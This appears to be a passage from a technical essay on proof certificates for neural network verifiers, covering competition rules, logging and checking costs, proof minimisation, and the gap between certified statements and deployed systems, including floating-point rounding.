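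Validation also takes a lot of processor time. In 2026 it took eight years, compared with nine for a full run of the verifiers. The organisers cut the limit for checking a correctness witness from 15 minutes to five, to encourage witnesses that are much easier to check than the original problem. Evidence from HWMCC suggests that this could work, because better certificates existed for five of the six problems with slow witnesses.

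The contrast with HWMCC goes back to an argument in 2006. Froleyks and colleagues recount that Daniel Kröning and Armin Biere wanted a model checking competition based on logic gates, whose meaning is simple and clear, while Dirk Beyer proposed C. Both competitions came about, and the gate-based one has simpler certificates. Beyer and Strejček write that clear formal semantics are "painfully missing for languages like C and Java". In 2026 they added a trial category in SV-LIB, a language designed to have such semantics.

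### Where certificates spread slowly

Inviting teams to submit proofs may achieve little, as SMT-COMP, the annual competition for SMT solvers, shows. These solvers handle formulas that combine logic with arithmetic, arrays and other kinds of data. As early as 2005, the competition offered special recognition to solvers that could produce proofs. Each team chose its own checker, and the organisers tested only fairly small formulas.

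SMT-COMP later tried a Proof Exhibition Track. Teams again brought their own formats and checkers, which the competition planned to have a panel of experts assess but not rank. Four solvers entered the track in 2023, the same number as the year before, while 22 entered the main track, according to SMT-COMP (2023).

*21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)* (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, 2026) sets out rules for five tracks, none of which is for proofs. When a problem has no known answer, an "unsat" verdict counts as correct unless another solver answers "sat", and the organisers leave disputed problems out of the scores. A false "unsat" verdict that no other solver contradicts therefore earns full credit, as it does at VNN-COMP. In one track, solvers must return a small set of statements that already contradict each other, but the organisers check that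 set by running other solvers on it and comparing how many answer "unsat" and how many answer "sat".

Quantified Boolean formulas (QBF) add "for all" and "there exists" to the formulas that SAT solvers handle. The language is almost as simple as that of SAT, yet certificates have not become standard, so a simple problem language is not enough by itself to make them so. Froleyks and colleagues note that QBF competitions once had a track for solvers with certificates, but that its organisers found few solvers able to take part. Research continues, and *Proceedings of the 26th Conference on Formal Methods in Computer-Aided Design* (Dutertre and Könighofer, 2026) includes a paper on a parallel QBF framework that produces certificates.

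A MaxSAT certificate must show that no other assignment satisfies more clauses. The annual evaluation of MaxSAT solvers first requested proofs in 2024, eight years after the SAT competition began requiring them in its main track. One obstacle was that no practical proof format covered the solvers' different methods until VeriPB.

Some MaxSAT solvers, like the leading neural network verifiers, use branch and bound. In *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving*, Vandesande, Coll and Bogaerts (2026) added proof logging to MaxCDCL, the dominant solver of this type. They found that logging caused limited overhead but that checking the proofs "remains a challenge". Branch-and-bound solvers can therefore write proofs, but those proofs can take too long to check even when logging adds little overhead.

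Proofs can also take up a lot of storage. At the 2026 competition for pseudo-Boolean solvers, which work with inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1, CRIL (2026) counted more than 5 TB of proofs. Only 700 GB came from runs that ended in an answer needing a proof. A solver has to start logging before it is clear whether the run will succeed, so most of the data was useless.

### Conditions for a successful rule

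The SAT competition and HWMCC's bit-level track differ from the slower cases in four ways. Both started with one simple certificate format, and their organisers supplied the checker. Each used a single problem language with a precise meaning. Solvers could also build certificates from information they already had, because SAT solvers learn clauses anyway and many model checkers finish a proof by finding an invariant such as "the number is even".

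| Competition | Problems | Certificates for the verdict that nothing can go wrong, or that no solution exists | Who provides the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT Competition | Lists of clauses | Compulsory in the main track | Organisers |
| HWMCC, bit-level safety | Gates and latches | Compulsory | Organisers |
| SV-COMP | C and Java programs | Required in some categories | Competing teams |
| SMT-COMP | Formulas over many kinds of data | No track in 2026 | Each team, in earlier proof tracks |
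| VNN-COMP | Networks with many kinds of layer | Not required | Nobody yet |

These are only a few cases, and the four features tend to occur together, so we cannot tell how much each one matters. A simple problem language, for example, makes it easier to design a format and write a checker. The SAT competition now accepts several formats, which suggests that a single format matters most at the start.

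Of the conditions, neural network verification comes closest to meeting the one about language. All verifiers in VNN-COMP read the same file formats for networks and claims, and a plain ReLU network has a clear mathematical meaning. Rounding and other kinds of layer complicate that meaning, so on this condition the field lies between HWMCC and SV-COMP.

Neural network verification partly meets the condition that certificates should be close to what solvers already compute. Marabou and α,β-CROWN compute much of what a certificate needs, although some of α,β-CROWN's steps are harder to record. A witness circuit avoids much of this difficulty because it shows why a circuit is safe without recording the search that found the reason, so programs with very different methods can use the same format. The nearest equivalent for neural networks would be a tree of cases with evidence at each leaf. A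 verifier could simplify this tree after its search, but the tree may be far larger than the network.

Neural network verification does not yet have a common certificate format or an official checker. APTP, which two leading verifiers can already write, is the most promising starting point. Its checker relies on Gurobi, but HWMCC also began with a checker, Certifaiger, that calls a solver. However, each of Certifaiger's checks covers a single step of a circuit, while a single APTP leaf may still be a hard problem.

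Before HWMCC's organisers imposed their certificate rule, some of them had been publishing and revising certificate formats since 2021. By the 2024 event they also had a checker, a reference program and a tool for generating test circuits. Neural network verification has research prototypes of a format and a checker, but most verifier developers have not yet had to support them.

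## What certificates cost in neural network verification

The fourth premise, that the burden of certificates is bearable, covers four burdens. Logging slows the verifier, the files take up storage, checking them takes time, and some problems go unsolved because the verifier must switch off techniques it cannot log. Researchers have measured the first three on small networks. The last is the hardest to measure and may be the largest.

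### Slower solving

In 2022, Isac and colleagues measured how much time proof logging adds on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that give collision-avoidance advice to aircraft. Each network has six layers of 50 neurons. They tested four properties per network, for a total of 180 queries, and Marabou returned unsat on 113. Logging added 5.7% to the solving time on average, and checking a proof took 66.5% less time than solving the query.

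Marabou can tighten bounds thousands of times in one run, and storing a separate proof of each new bound would soon fill the memory. Instead, it keeps one list of multipliers for each variable's current lower bound and another for its upper bound, and updates each list when its bound changes. The space for these lists does not grow with the number of times Marabou tightens a bound. Bounds that depend on how ReLU behaves need more space, because each one adds a lemma to the proof.

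The 5.7% figure does not include the slowdown from running Marabou without some of its bound-tightening methods. Isac and colleagues had not yet adapted all of these methods to proof logging, so they switched off the ones that could not be logged.

Logging also adds overhead when a verifier ends up finding a counterexample, since the verdict isn't known in advance. The verifier can instead run first without logging and repeat the run with logging only if the verdict is unsat. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* proposes a procedure that uses this order. An unsat verdict then requires two runs, but counterexamples and timeouts don't produce useless files like those that filled most of the storage at the 2026 pseudo-Boolean competition.

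### File size against checking effort

The size of a certificate depends mainly on how much the verifier records about each case. Suppose a verifier splits a problem into 100,000 cases and describes the network with 10,000 equations. If it records one 8-byte multiplier per equation, each case takes 80 kilobytes and the whole certificate takes 8 gigabytes.

Recording only the case splits takes far less space. A tree with 100,000 leaves has 99,999 splits, and four bytes are enough to identify the neuron at each split, so the record takes about 0.4 megabytes. APTP, the format that records only splits, is less compact because it stores the full path to every leaf as text. If the tree is balanced, each path has about 17 splits of about 13 characters each, and the file takes about 22 megabytes.

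The smaller file takes more work to check. A checker that has the multipliers only needs to multiply and add. If each equation has 1,000 nonzero weights, that takes ten million multiplications per leaf, or roughly 17 minutes for the whole tree at a billion multiplications per second. A checker that has only the splits must find the multipliers by solving a linear program at every leaf. At one second each, that would take 28 hours on one processor core. Leaves with undecided neurons can take much longer, because the solver may have to split them again. In either case, many cores can share the work, since each leaf is a separate problem.

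As a middle option, a verifier that propagates bounds could store one slope for each undecided neuron, and the checker could recompute the bounds from these slopes. With 600 undecided neurons, the slopes would take 4.8 kilobytes per leaf, or 480 megabytes for the tree. A complete record for α,β-CROWN would be larger, because the verifier also optimises the bounds of intermediate layers, which may need their own slopes.

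Many real proof trees are much smaller than the one in this example. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* reports an average of 230 leaves for trees from α,β-CROWN and 95 for trees from NeuralSAT. At 80 kilobytes per leaf, multipliers for 230 leaves would take about 18 megabytes. This is a low estimate, since many of those leaves would need further splits before multipliers could close them. Marabou's trees for the ACAS Xu networks were larger, with about 13,000 leaves on average.

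### Removing steps that a proof does not need

The simplest method in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* keeps only the lemmas that at least one leaf of the proof tree relies on, directly or through other lemmas. Marabou can delete the rest as soon as it finishes the part of the tree they belong to.

A second method also removes lemmas that a leaf uses but could do without. Suppose the multipliers at a leaf produce an equation whose left side should be 0 but is at most −2. One of the bounds used comes from a lemma that lowered a variable's upper limit from 1 to 0. Without the lemma, the left side could be as high as −1, which is still a contradiction, so the proof does not need the lemma. The method drops the lemmas with the smallest effect first, which removes as many as possible from that leaf. A third method works across the whole proof and first tries to drop lemmas that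 depend on many others.

The researchers tested these methods on six benchmarks, running each query on a single processor. Queries on the larger networks (ACAS Xu and CORA) were allowed 16 GB of memory and five hours, and the others 2 GB and two and a half hours. The table gives averages without minimisation and with the third method. Proof size is the number of lists of multipliers, counting leaves and lemmas.

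| Benchmark | Hidden neurons | Proof size | Solving time (s) | Checking time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 302,021 → 53,145 | 266 → 288 | 66 → 8.2 |
| cersyve (control systems) | 65 to 198 | 163,592 → 51,493 | 87 → 105 | 14 → 2.8 |
| CORA (handwritten digits) | 1,750 | 49,202 → 11,550 | 1,278 → 1,406 | 1,633 → 365 |
| MaxLeaky (wine types) | 112 | 55,343 → 34,847 | 61 → 60 | 2.7 → 1.9 |
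| Robot navigation | 32 | 25,550 → 8,027 | 0.55 → 0.59 | 0.32 → 0.11 |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 128 | 55,067 → 10,063 | 15 → 16 | 5.9 → 1.0 |

Proofs became 37% to 82% smaller, and checking time fell by about 30% to 88%. Solving took 7% to 20% longer on five of the benchmarks and was slightly faster on MaxLeaky, possibly because the new version stores its data more efficiently.

Describing an ACAS Xu network takes about 600 equations, two for each neuron. If Marabou stored every multiplier in 8 bytes, the memory needed for the average proof would shrink from about 1.4 gigabytes to 260 megabytes.

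On CORA, checking the original proofs took longer than solving the queries, so a proof can be slow to check even when the checker does no searching. Solving and checking together took 2,911 seconds on average without minimisation and 1,771 with the third method. The simplest method was slightly faster at 1,719 seconds because it spent less time minimising proofs, although its proofs were larger. Solving took 320 seconds longer with the second method than with the simplest, but each check took 190 seconds less, so the second method takes less time overall once a second reader checks the proof.

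These averages include only queries that every version solved, which leaves out the hardest ones. The failures are therefore just as important:

| Benchmark | Queries | Unsat verdicts | Timeouts | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 180 | 82 → 96 | 0 → 20 | 57 → 20 |
| CORA | 189 | 107 → 119 | 81 → 69 | 0 → 0 |
| MaxLeaky | 177 | 163 → 160 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 5 |
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 196 → 215 | 13 → 42 | 272 → 224 |

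Without minimisation, Marabou ran out of memory on almost a third of the ACAS Xu queries and a quarter of the safeNLP queries. Minimisation helped on both, but some of the queries that no longer ran out of memory timed out instead. With the simplest method, no ACAS Xu query ran out of memory, 29 timed out, and the number of unsat verdicts rose to 107, more than with either other method. On MaxLeaky, where the proofs shrank least, minimisation reduced the number of verdicts by a few. All versions solved every robot navigation query, and all ran out of memory on one of the twelve cersyve queries.

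More than a third of the CORA queries timed out after five hours. Marabou might have failed on many of these even without logging, but the tests did not include a run with logging off.

### Checking times

Checking takes much longer when the checker uses exact arithmetic and has a machine-checked proof of its own. Desmartin and colleagues compared the 2024 version of their Imandra checker with Marabou's ordinary C++ checker on 90 unsat queries about a robot navigation network. Marabou took about 0.92 seconds to solve a query and write the proof. The ordinary checker took about 0.05 seconds on average and the Imandra checker about 106 seconds, roughly 2,000 times as long.

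The networks in this benchmark have only 32 hidden neurons. If the same ratio held for the minimised CORA proofs, the Imandra checker would need about nine days for each. Exact fractions explain part of the difference because they can grow very long, but Desmartin and colleagues think much of it comes from data structures they chose to make the checker easier to prove correct. They expect faster data structures to help. Safe rounding would also avoid the slowdown from exact fractions.

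*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* reports a broader test of APTPchecker, the checker for proofs that record only case splits, on 400 unsat robustness problems from 16 networks. Eight are convolutional networks with 320 to 3,920 neurons, and eight are fully connected networks with 64 to 3,072 neurons and up to 1.7 million parameters. The tests ran on a machine with a 64-core processor, 128 GB of memory and an RTX 4090 graphics card. Each problem had a total time limit of 1,000 seconds for solving it, writing the proof and checking the proof.

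| Verifier and checker | Fully connected (200 problems) | Convolutional (200 problems) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT with APTPchecker | 186 | 177 | 363 (91%) |
| Marabou with its own checker | 69 | 1 | 70 (18%) |

This result is weak evidence about which checker is better, because Marabou must solve a problem before its checker can start, and NeuralSAT is a faster verifier that uses the graphics card. Marabou's checker may have failed on few of the proofs it received.

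A more useful figure is the share of completed proofs that APTPchecker confirmed, which ranged from 93.7% to 99.4% across two versions each of NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN. The checker failed even on some small trees, because individual leaves were too hard for its solver. The sample also favours easy problems. The researchers drew problems at random until they had 25 unsat ones for each network, so a verifier must already have been able to solve every problem included.

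Two shortcuts account for much of APTPchecker's speed. Before it tests any leaves, it looks for neurons that are always on or always off, which simplifies the problem. When it has ruled out a leaf, it tries to rule out the larger case above it, and if that works, it can skip the neighbouring leaf. The first shortcut raised the number of problems solved by 36%, the second by 5%, and both together by 46%. They also add 200 lines to a program of 600, so there is more code to trust, and they make the checker more like a verifier because it does more of its own reasoning.

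The balance between tree size and leaf difficulty also depends on the verifier. NeuralSAT produced smaller trees with harder leaves than α,β-CROWN did. A verifier could split further than it needs to, to give the checker more leaves that are easier to check. The researchers suggest using the fastest settings while a network is in development, then switching to settings that suit the checker once all the network's properties hold.

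None of these tests separately measures how much APTP logging slows NeuralSAT or α,β-CROWN. The slowdown is probably small, because the verifiers already track their splits, but that is an inference from how they work.

### Problems lost to techniques that cannot be logged

Writing certificates seems to be only a small burden for hardware model checkers. The 2024 competition winner wrote them, and checking them added 34% to its solving time. The burden could be greater for neural network verifiers because they combine many techniques, some of which have no proof rules yet. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* says that producing proofs limits a verifier in two ways, by using memory and by requiring such techniques to be disabled.

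To measure this cost, researchers would have to run a leading verifier on the same problems twice, once with all its techniques and once with only those it can log. The studies described here did not do this. The nearest substitute is to compare proof-producing Marabou with the verifiers in the 2026 competition on similar problems:

- The contest's safeNLP benchmark has 1,080 problems, as many as the version used to test proof minimisation. NeuralSAT correctly returned unsat on 390 of them. Marabou reached at most 219 unsat verdicts with proof logging, using the second minimisation method.
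- Three leading verifiers solved all 186 of the contest's ACAS Xu problems, which use 45 networks. Marabou solved at most 151 of its 180 queries on 45 such networks, counting both kinds of verdict.

The time limits make the gap more striking. The contest allowed an average of 20 seconds per safeNLP problem and just under two minutes per ACAS Xu problem, according to Ladner and colleagues, while Marabou had hours. However, the contest's verifiers ran on machines with graphics cards and use different methods, so logging may explain only a small part of the difference. Still, the comparison shows that a rule accepting only Marabou's kind of proof today would exclude many verdicts that other verifiers reach in seconds.

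Marabou, the verifier with the most developed proofs, did not enter the contest in 2026, so a contest rule would not immediately affect it.

### Why some proofs must be long

Isac and colleagues point out that if a proof format guaranteed short proofs for every network, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. This follows because finding a counterexample for a ReLU network is NP-complete, so we can translate every problem in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check, into a question about a network. The SAT ReLU benchmark does this for Boolean formulas.

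A certificate is short if its length and checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If every correct unsat verdict had a short certificate, every Boolean formula without a solution would have one too, because we could translate the formula into a network and use the network's certificate. The same would be true for every problem in coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers are easy to check.

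A tree with 20 splits on every path has about a million leaves, and one with 30 has about a billion. At 80 kilobytes of multipliers per leaf, the larger tree would need 86 terabytes of storage.

But this argument concerns the worst case, and a certificate rule applies only to verdicts that a verifier has reached. A verifier that returns unsat has finished its search, so a proof exists that is no longer than a full record of that search. Problems whose shortest proofs are extremely long will mostly end in timeouts, with or without logging. The same theoretical limit applies to SAT solvers, which still write proofs for the formulas they solve. The limit does matter to someone who needs a certificate for a particular network, because nobody can guarantee in advance that one of manageable size exists.

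A full record of even a short search may be far too large to log, because graphics processors carry out so many calculations per second. A practical certificate therefore depends on finding a small part of the calculation, such as splits, slopes or multipliers, from which a checker can reconstruct the rest.

### Proving a smaller network instead

Another way to shorten a proof is to verify a smaller network that covers every output of the original. The verifier CORA builds such networks by merging neurons whose values lie in similar ranges. One part of the certificate then proves the claim for the smaller network, and the other proves that this network does cover the original's outputs.

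*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* illustrates the second part with three neurons that feed into one output. Over the whole input set, the first two are always 0 and the third lies between 0.09 and 0.11. Their weights are 1, 1 and −5, so together they contribute between −0.55 and −0.45 to the output. The smaller network drops all three neurons and adds an unknown number from that range to the output. It can still produce every output of the original network, along with some that the original cannot.

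If the claim holds for the smaller network, it also holds for the original. A checker verifies the merge by confirming that the remaining weights are unchanged and recalculating the range, without having to decide which neurons to merge. Marabou can treat the unknown number as an extra input with lower and upper limits, then write its usual kind of proof.

Fewer neurons mean shorter lists of multipliers and often fewer splits. But each merge makes the network's outputs less precise, and a network that is too imprecise may have a counterexample that the original does not. The verifier must then restore some neurons and try again. The proposal is work in progress, with no implementation or measurements, so it is not yet known whether the savings outweigh these extra rounds. It would, however, let verifiers log one technique that they cannot log yet.

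### From small networks to competition benchmarks

The largest network in these certificate tests has about 1.7 million parameters. The VNN-COMP 2026 benchmarks include VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 input values, and image-generating networks with up to 68 million parameters. VGGNet16 is about 80 times as large as the largest network in the APTPchecker tests and about 10,000 times as large as an ACAS Xu network.

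A network's size alone is a poor predictor of how long its proof will be. Proofs for the small ACAS Xu networks had six times as many lists of multipliers as those for the much larger CORA network, though each list was shorter. A large network can have a very short proof if the verifier's first bounds are tight enough. But a checker has to process the whole network at least once, and usually again for each leaf, so its work per leaf grows with the network's size.

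Unsupported layer types are a more definite obstacle. APTPchecker supports fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU. Its developers had to leave out residual networks, in which some connections skip layers, but they see this as a programming limitation, not a fundamental one. Marabou's proofs also cover some other piecewise linear functions, such as the leaky ReLU and max pooling in the MaxLeaky network. In the overview by Ladner and colleagues, only 11 of 25 benchmarks consist entirely of fully connected or convolutional layers with ReLU, ignoring dropout layers, which do nothing after training. Others contain residual connections, sigmoid or trigonometric functions, or the softmax function that transformers use.

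A study of proof minimisation by the developers of Marabou's proof production included every VNN-COMP benchmark to which the proof-producing version of Marabou "reasonably scales". There were four: ACAS Xu, cersyve, safeNLP and part of CORA.

Certificates therefore seem practical to produce and check for ReLU networks with up to about a million parameters, if a verifier can already solve the problem within minutes. At that scale, APTPchecker confirms most proofs on one well-equipped machine, though it relies on Gurobi. Replaying recorded multipliers avoids the need for Gurobi, but so far this works only for a slower verifier and uses considerable memory. These studies did not measure logging, storage or checking for transformers or networks with tens of millions of parameters.

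## What an accepted certificate does and does not establish

The fifth premise is that the certified statement matters for assurance. Suppose a checker accepts a certificate for an unsat verdict, and everything in its trusted base works correctly. Then this sentence is true:

For this network file, read with this arithmetic, no input in this set violates this property.

"The deployed system is robust" is a much broader claim than the one an accepted certificate establishes. Supporting it takes several more steps, and most of them need evidence that the certificate does not contain.

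### What the sentence means

VNN-COMP uses the ONNX format for network files and a language called VNN-LIB for question files. A question lists conditions on a network's inputs and outputs, and it is unsatisfiable if no input makes them all true at once. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB did not precisely define what a question means. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) provides a precise definition, formalised in the theorem prover Agda.

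If the input conditions contradict each other, the question is unsatisfiable for every network. Suppose a typing error gives one pixel a lower limit of 0.6 and an upper limit of 0.4. No image meets both limits, so a verifier can correctly return unsat without analyzing the network, and a correct checker will accept the proof. To rule this out, the certificate could include one input that meets all the conditions. For an ordinary robustness claim, the original image can serve as this input.

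Mistakes in the output conditions are harder to catch. For a frog picture, the file must list one condition for each of the nine other classes and join them with "or". If the author writes "and" instead, a counterexample has to make all nine classes score at least as high as "frog" at once. A network that misclassifies the frog as a cat could then still get an unsat verdict. The checker has no way to compare the conditions with what the author intended, so a person has to read them.

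A VNN-LIB question does not specify a network file. The user pairs the two when starting the verifier, so people can reuse a question after re-exporting a network. A certificate therefore has to identify the file, for example with a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

Even then, the file's meaning is not fully specified. ONNX has no formal definition, and Cordeiro and colleagues found that its documentation described convolution, one of the most common operations, in a single sentence. A working group set up in 2024 is defining a subset of ONNX for safety-related systems, but according to Roy and colleagues it has not announced a release date. Roy and colleagues let the ONNX version determine what each operation means, so a certificate should also record that version.

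### From a network to a system

Cordeiro and colleagues divide the argument that a whole program is safe into three proofs. The first shows that the network has a certain property. The second shows that the property still makes sense in real-world terms once other code has prepared the inputs and interpreted the outputs. The third shows that any component with that real-world property makes the program safe.

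*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) applies this scheme to a car following another car that moves at constant speed. If the rear car is closing the gap at speed v and brakes at rate B, the gap shrinks by v²/(2B) before it stops closing. At 20 metres per second and a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared, that is 40 metres. In this deliberately simple example, the network must brake at rate B or harder whenever the gap is larger than v²/(2B).

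A verifier can prove that the network has this property and write a certificate for it. The certificate does not cover the code that converts metres and metres per second into the network's own scale from −1 to 1. If that code receives the speed in kilometres per hour, the network gets the wrong input and the proof no longer applies to the car. The equations of motion need a separate proof, which assumes that the front car keeps its speed and that the brakes deliver the rate B.

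Without a proof about the whole system, good answers from the network may not prevent an accident. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks are the field's oldest benchmark, and most work on them checks single answers, such as whether the network ever reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is approaching head-on. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, instead studied what happens when the aircraft follow the advice and the network then advises again, and found situations that end in collisions.

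Image classifiers pose a further problem because nobody can define in pixel values what makes a picture show a pedestrian. Researchers instead use small regions around known examples, and a new picture of a pedestrian may lie outside all of them.

### Valid certificates with little value

A valid certificate may cover a different network from the one in use. Developers often verify an ONNX copy of a network but ship the original, or compress the network after verifying it. Comparing the files' fingerprints reveals the mismatch, and shipping the verified file avoids it. But the software that runs the file may still merge layers or otherwise rearrange the calculation to save time.

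The certified radius may also be too small to matter. At ε = 2/255, brightening a whole picture by three steps out of 255 already falls outside the claim, though few people would notice the change. A slight rotation can alter many pixel values by much more. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, an essay on certified defences, add that a radius in one measure of distance may offer little protection in another. For a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 values, a certificate with a Euclidean radius of 0.5 guarantees protection against changing all values at once only up to

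0.5/√3072 ≈ 0.009,

or about 2.3 steps out of 255.

A network can also be robustly wrong. One that answers "frog" for every picture is robust at every radius, but on CIFAR-10, where the ten classes are equally common, it is right 10% of the time. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only correctly classified test pictures, but it requires the right answers, which are not available for the pictures a deployed system receives. If an attacker changes a frog picture until the network answers "cat", the changed picture may have a valid certificate of its own, showing that the network also answers "cat" for nearby pictures. Cullen and colleagues point out that a certificate therefore does not show whether someone has tampered with the picture.

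### Real numbers and rounded sums

Most proofs treat a network as a function on real numbers. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV among the verifiers that do so. Deployed networks usually compute with 32-bit floating-point numbers, so the order in which terms are added can change the sum.

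In exact arithmetic, a neuron that adds 0.5 four times and 16,777,216 once, then subtracts 16,777,216, outputs 2. In 32-bit floating point, the output depends on the order of addition, because neighbouring numbers just above 16,777,216 are 2 apart. If the computer adds the halves first, it gets 2, then 16,777,218, and finally 2. If it starts with 16,777,216, the sum rounds back to 16,777,216 after each half is added, and the final result is 0.

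The ONNX format does not fix the order of floating-point additions. That order can depend on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the network handles at once.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used such sums to build backdoors. They added a detector neuron to an MNIST network. The neuron receives constant inputs, so its output depends only on how the computer carries out the sum. One output value leaves the network unaffected, with 98.11% accuracy, and another reduces its accuracy to 0.11%.

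The Precision detector distinguishes 32-bit from 64-bit arithmetic. Three others respond to the order of addition. Order2 works like the example above but with 512 small terms, and Order3 uses 512 ones, so that fewer orders trigger it. The researchers tried the order-based backdoors in eight environments, combining two software libraries, ordinary and graphics processors, and batches of one or ten images. They then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on 100 test images, and a verifier passed if it declared none of the images robust.

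| Detector | Configurations that missed the backdoor | Where the backdoor opened |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 10 of 10 | At whichever precision its designers chose |
| Order1 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 8 environments |
| Order2 | 6 of 10 | 1 of 8 environments |
| Order3 | 10 of 10 | None of the 8 environments |

The six configurations that missed Order2 belong to MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN. α,β-CROWN uses the last two. DeepPoly, DeepZ and two refinements of them detected it, but Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, since these methods do not cover every order in general. Order3 is the weakest evidence of practical danger, because no tested environment triggered it. Precision is more worrying, because a verifier that works in 64 bits can pass a network that fails on nearly every image when run in 32 bits, the usual format for deployment.

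A checker with exact arithmetic would not help here. It computes 2 for the neuron in the example whatever the order, and it correctly accepts a proof that the exact network behaves well. Exact arithmetic removes rounding errors from the proof, including any the verifier made during its search, but the deployed network still rounds. Safe rounding in the checker has the same limitation, because it produces a range that is sure to contain the exact answer of 2 but need not contain 0.

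Szász and colleagues show that bounds can cover the deployed network if its order of operations is fixed and known, and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules. A certificate for such a network would have to specify the environment it runs in as well as the network file. Changing the batch size or software library could then make the certificate inapplicable.

### Allowing for the network's rounding

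Ordinary networks seem much less exposed to this problem than backdoored ones. Murray tested the verified Lipschitz program that he wrote in Dafny with Tobler and other colleagues. The program calculates exactly, but its guarantee holds only if the network does too. On its three image networks, false certificates existed only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, an attack on every certified test image found no image within those distances that the deployed network classified differently.

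The result changed when Murray altered the networks' weights. In the MNIST network, he added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and made the output layer subtract the effect. The changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the huge intermediate values cause rounding errors that remain after the subtraction. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the program still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. The attack refuted 24 of those certificates. Similar changes led to 204 refuted certificates for Fashion MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, and 370 for CIFAR-10. These counts are minimums, because an attack can miss counterexamples.

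Murray's remedy is to demand a larger lead for the winning class. The original program requires a lead of more than Lε, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant. Murray requires

m − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0,

where m is the lead that the deployed network actually computes for the original input. E₁ limits the rounding error in that lead, and E₂ limits the error for any other input within distance ε. L applies only in exact arithmetic, so the argument has to pass from the computed lead to the exact one at the original input, then to the exact lead at the other input, and finally back to a computed lead. Each crossing between exact and computed values uses up one of the two error limits.

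The error limits come from a standard bound that holds for any order of addition. In 32-bit arithmetic, the bound for a sum of n terms is roughly n × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of the terms' absolute values. The neuron in the example has six terms whose absolute values add up to about 33.6 million, so the bound is about 12. The computed result could lie anywhere between −10 and 14, a range that includes 0. Murray's check doesn't have to identify the order of addition that causes the problem. It certified no images at the usual radii for the three altered networks.

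Accounting for rounding error reduces the number of inputs the method certifies. On the unaltered MNIST network, the share of certified test images fell only from 95.74% to 95.50%, but on CIFAR-10 it fell from 46.12% to 18.90%. Measuring some of the rounding error with a 64-bit run, instead of assuming the worst case, raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 32.95%. At 16-bit precision, the method certified no inputs.

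Murray's approach also covers only plain fully connected networks so far, and it does not model special hardware routines that combine several operations. Murray proved the theory in the theorem prover Rocq, but the program that applies it is ordinary Python code. Other certificates could still account for deployment in a similar way. A checker could first confirm a lower bound on the exact lead, then subtract a separately proved limit on rounding error.

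### Verifying the program itself

Another approach is to translate the network into C and verify the program, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a rounding error this can catch. In exact arithmetic, the SoftSign function, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, its value is 0.9375 at 15 but slightly lower at the third representable number above 15.

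NeuroCodeBench 2.0 is a set of 912 C programs with known answers. Eight general software verifiers were tested on it, with 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, a verifier gave the correct answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong answer for 3%, and no verdict for the rest. More than a fifth of the definite answers were wrong, although nearly all of these were false alarms. Only one verifier, PeSCo, declared unsafe programs safe, which it did ten times.

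Single layers were the easiest category, with an average of 42% solved correctly, compared with 3% and 0% for two groups of small networks from VNN-COMP. ESBMC, a verifier that the researchers help develop, solved 162 programs without an error, but most of the whole networks were too large for it. Software verification therefore can't yet replace certificates for the exact network.

The translation also revealed a mismatch in networks nobody had manipulated. VNN-COMP verifiers had found counterexamples for 208 of the translated claims, but for two of those claims none of the counterexamples worked in C.

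Networks that compute with integers avoid much of the trouble. Integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as no intermediate value grows too large for its format, so a proof can describe exactly what the hardware does. Developers already convert many networks to 8-bit integers to save memory and power. As Cordeiro and colleagues explain, though, verifying these networks requires different methods from those in α,β-CROWN and Marabou, and therefore different certificates.

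### Guarantees that rest on probability

Some robustness methods never try to prove that a counterexample is impossible. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of a picture and gives the class that the network chooses most often. If p is a lower limit on how often it chooses the winning class, q is an upper limit for the runner-up, and σ is the strength of the noise, the answer stays the same within a Euclidean radius of

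r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve.

Suppose the network labels all of 10,000 noisy copies "frog". With 99.9% confidence, it would choose "frog" for at least 99.93% of all possible noisy copies. With σ = 0.25, the radius is about 0.8. The radius formula is a theorem, but p and q are estimated from a sample. If someone certifies 10,000 pictures this way, up to about ten certificates could be false on average. The guarantee also applies to the averaged classifier, not the original network.

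Others could still check much of this if a researcher published the network and the random generator's starting number. A checker could then recreate the noise, rerun the network and recalculate the radius. But a developer could try many starting numbers and publish the best result. A checker that chose the starting number itself would prevent that, but it would have to repeat all the sampling.

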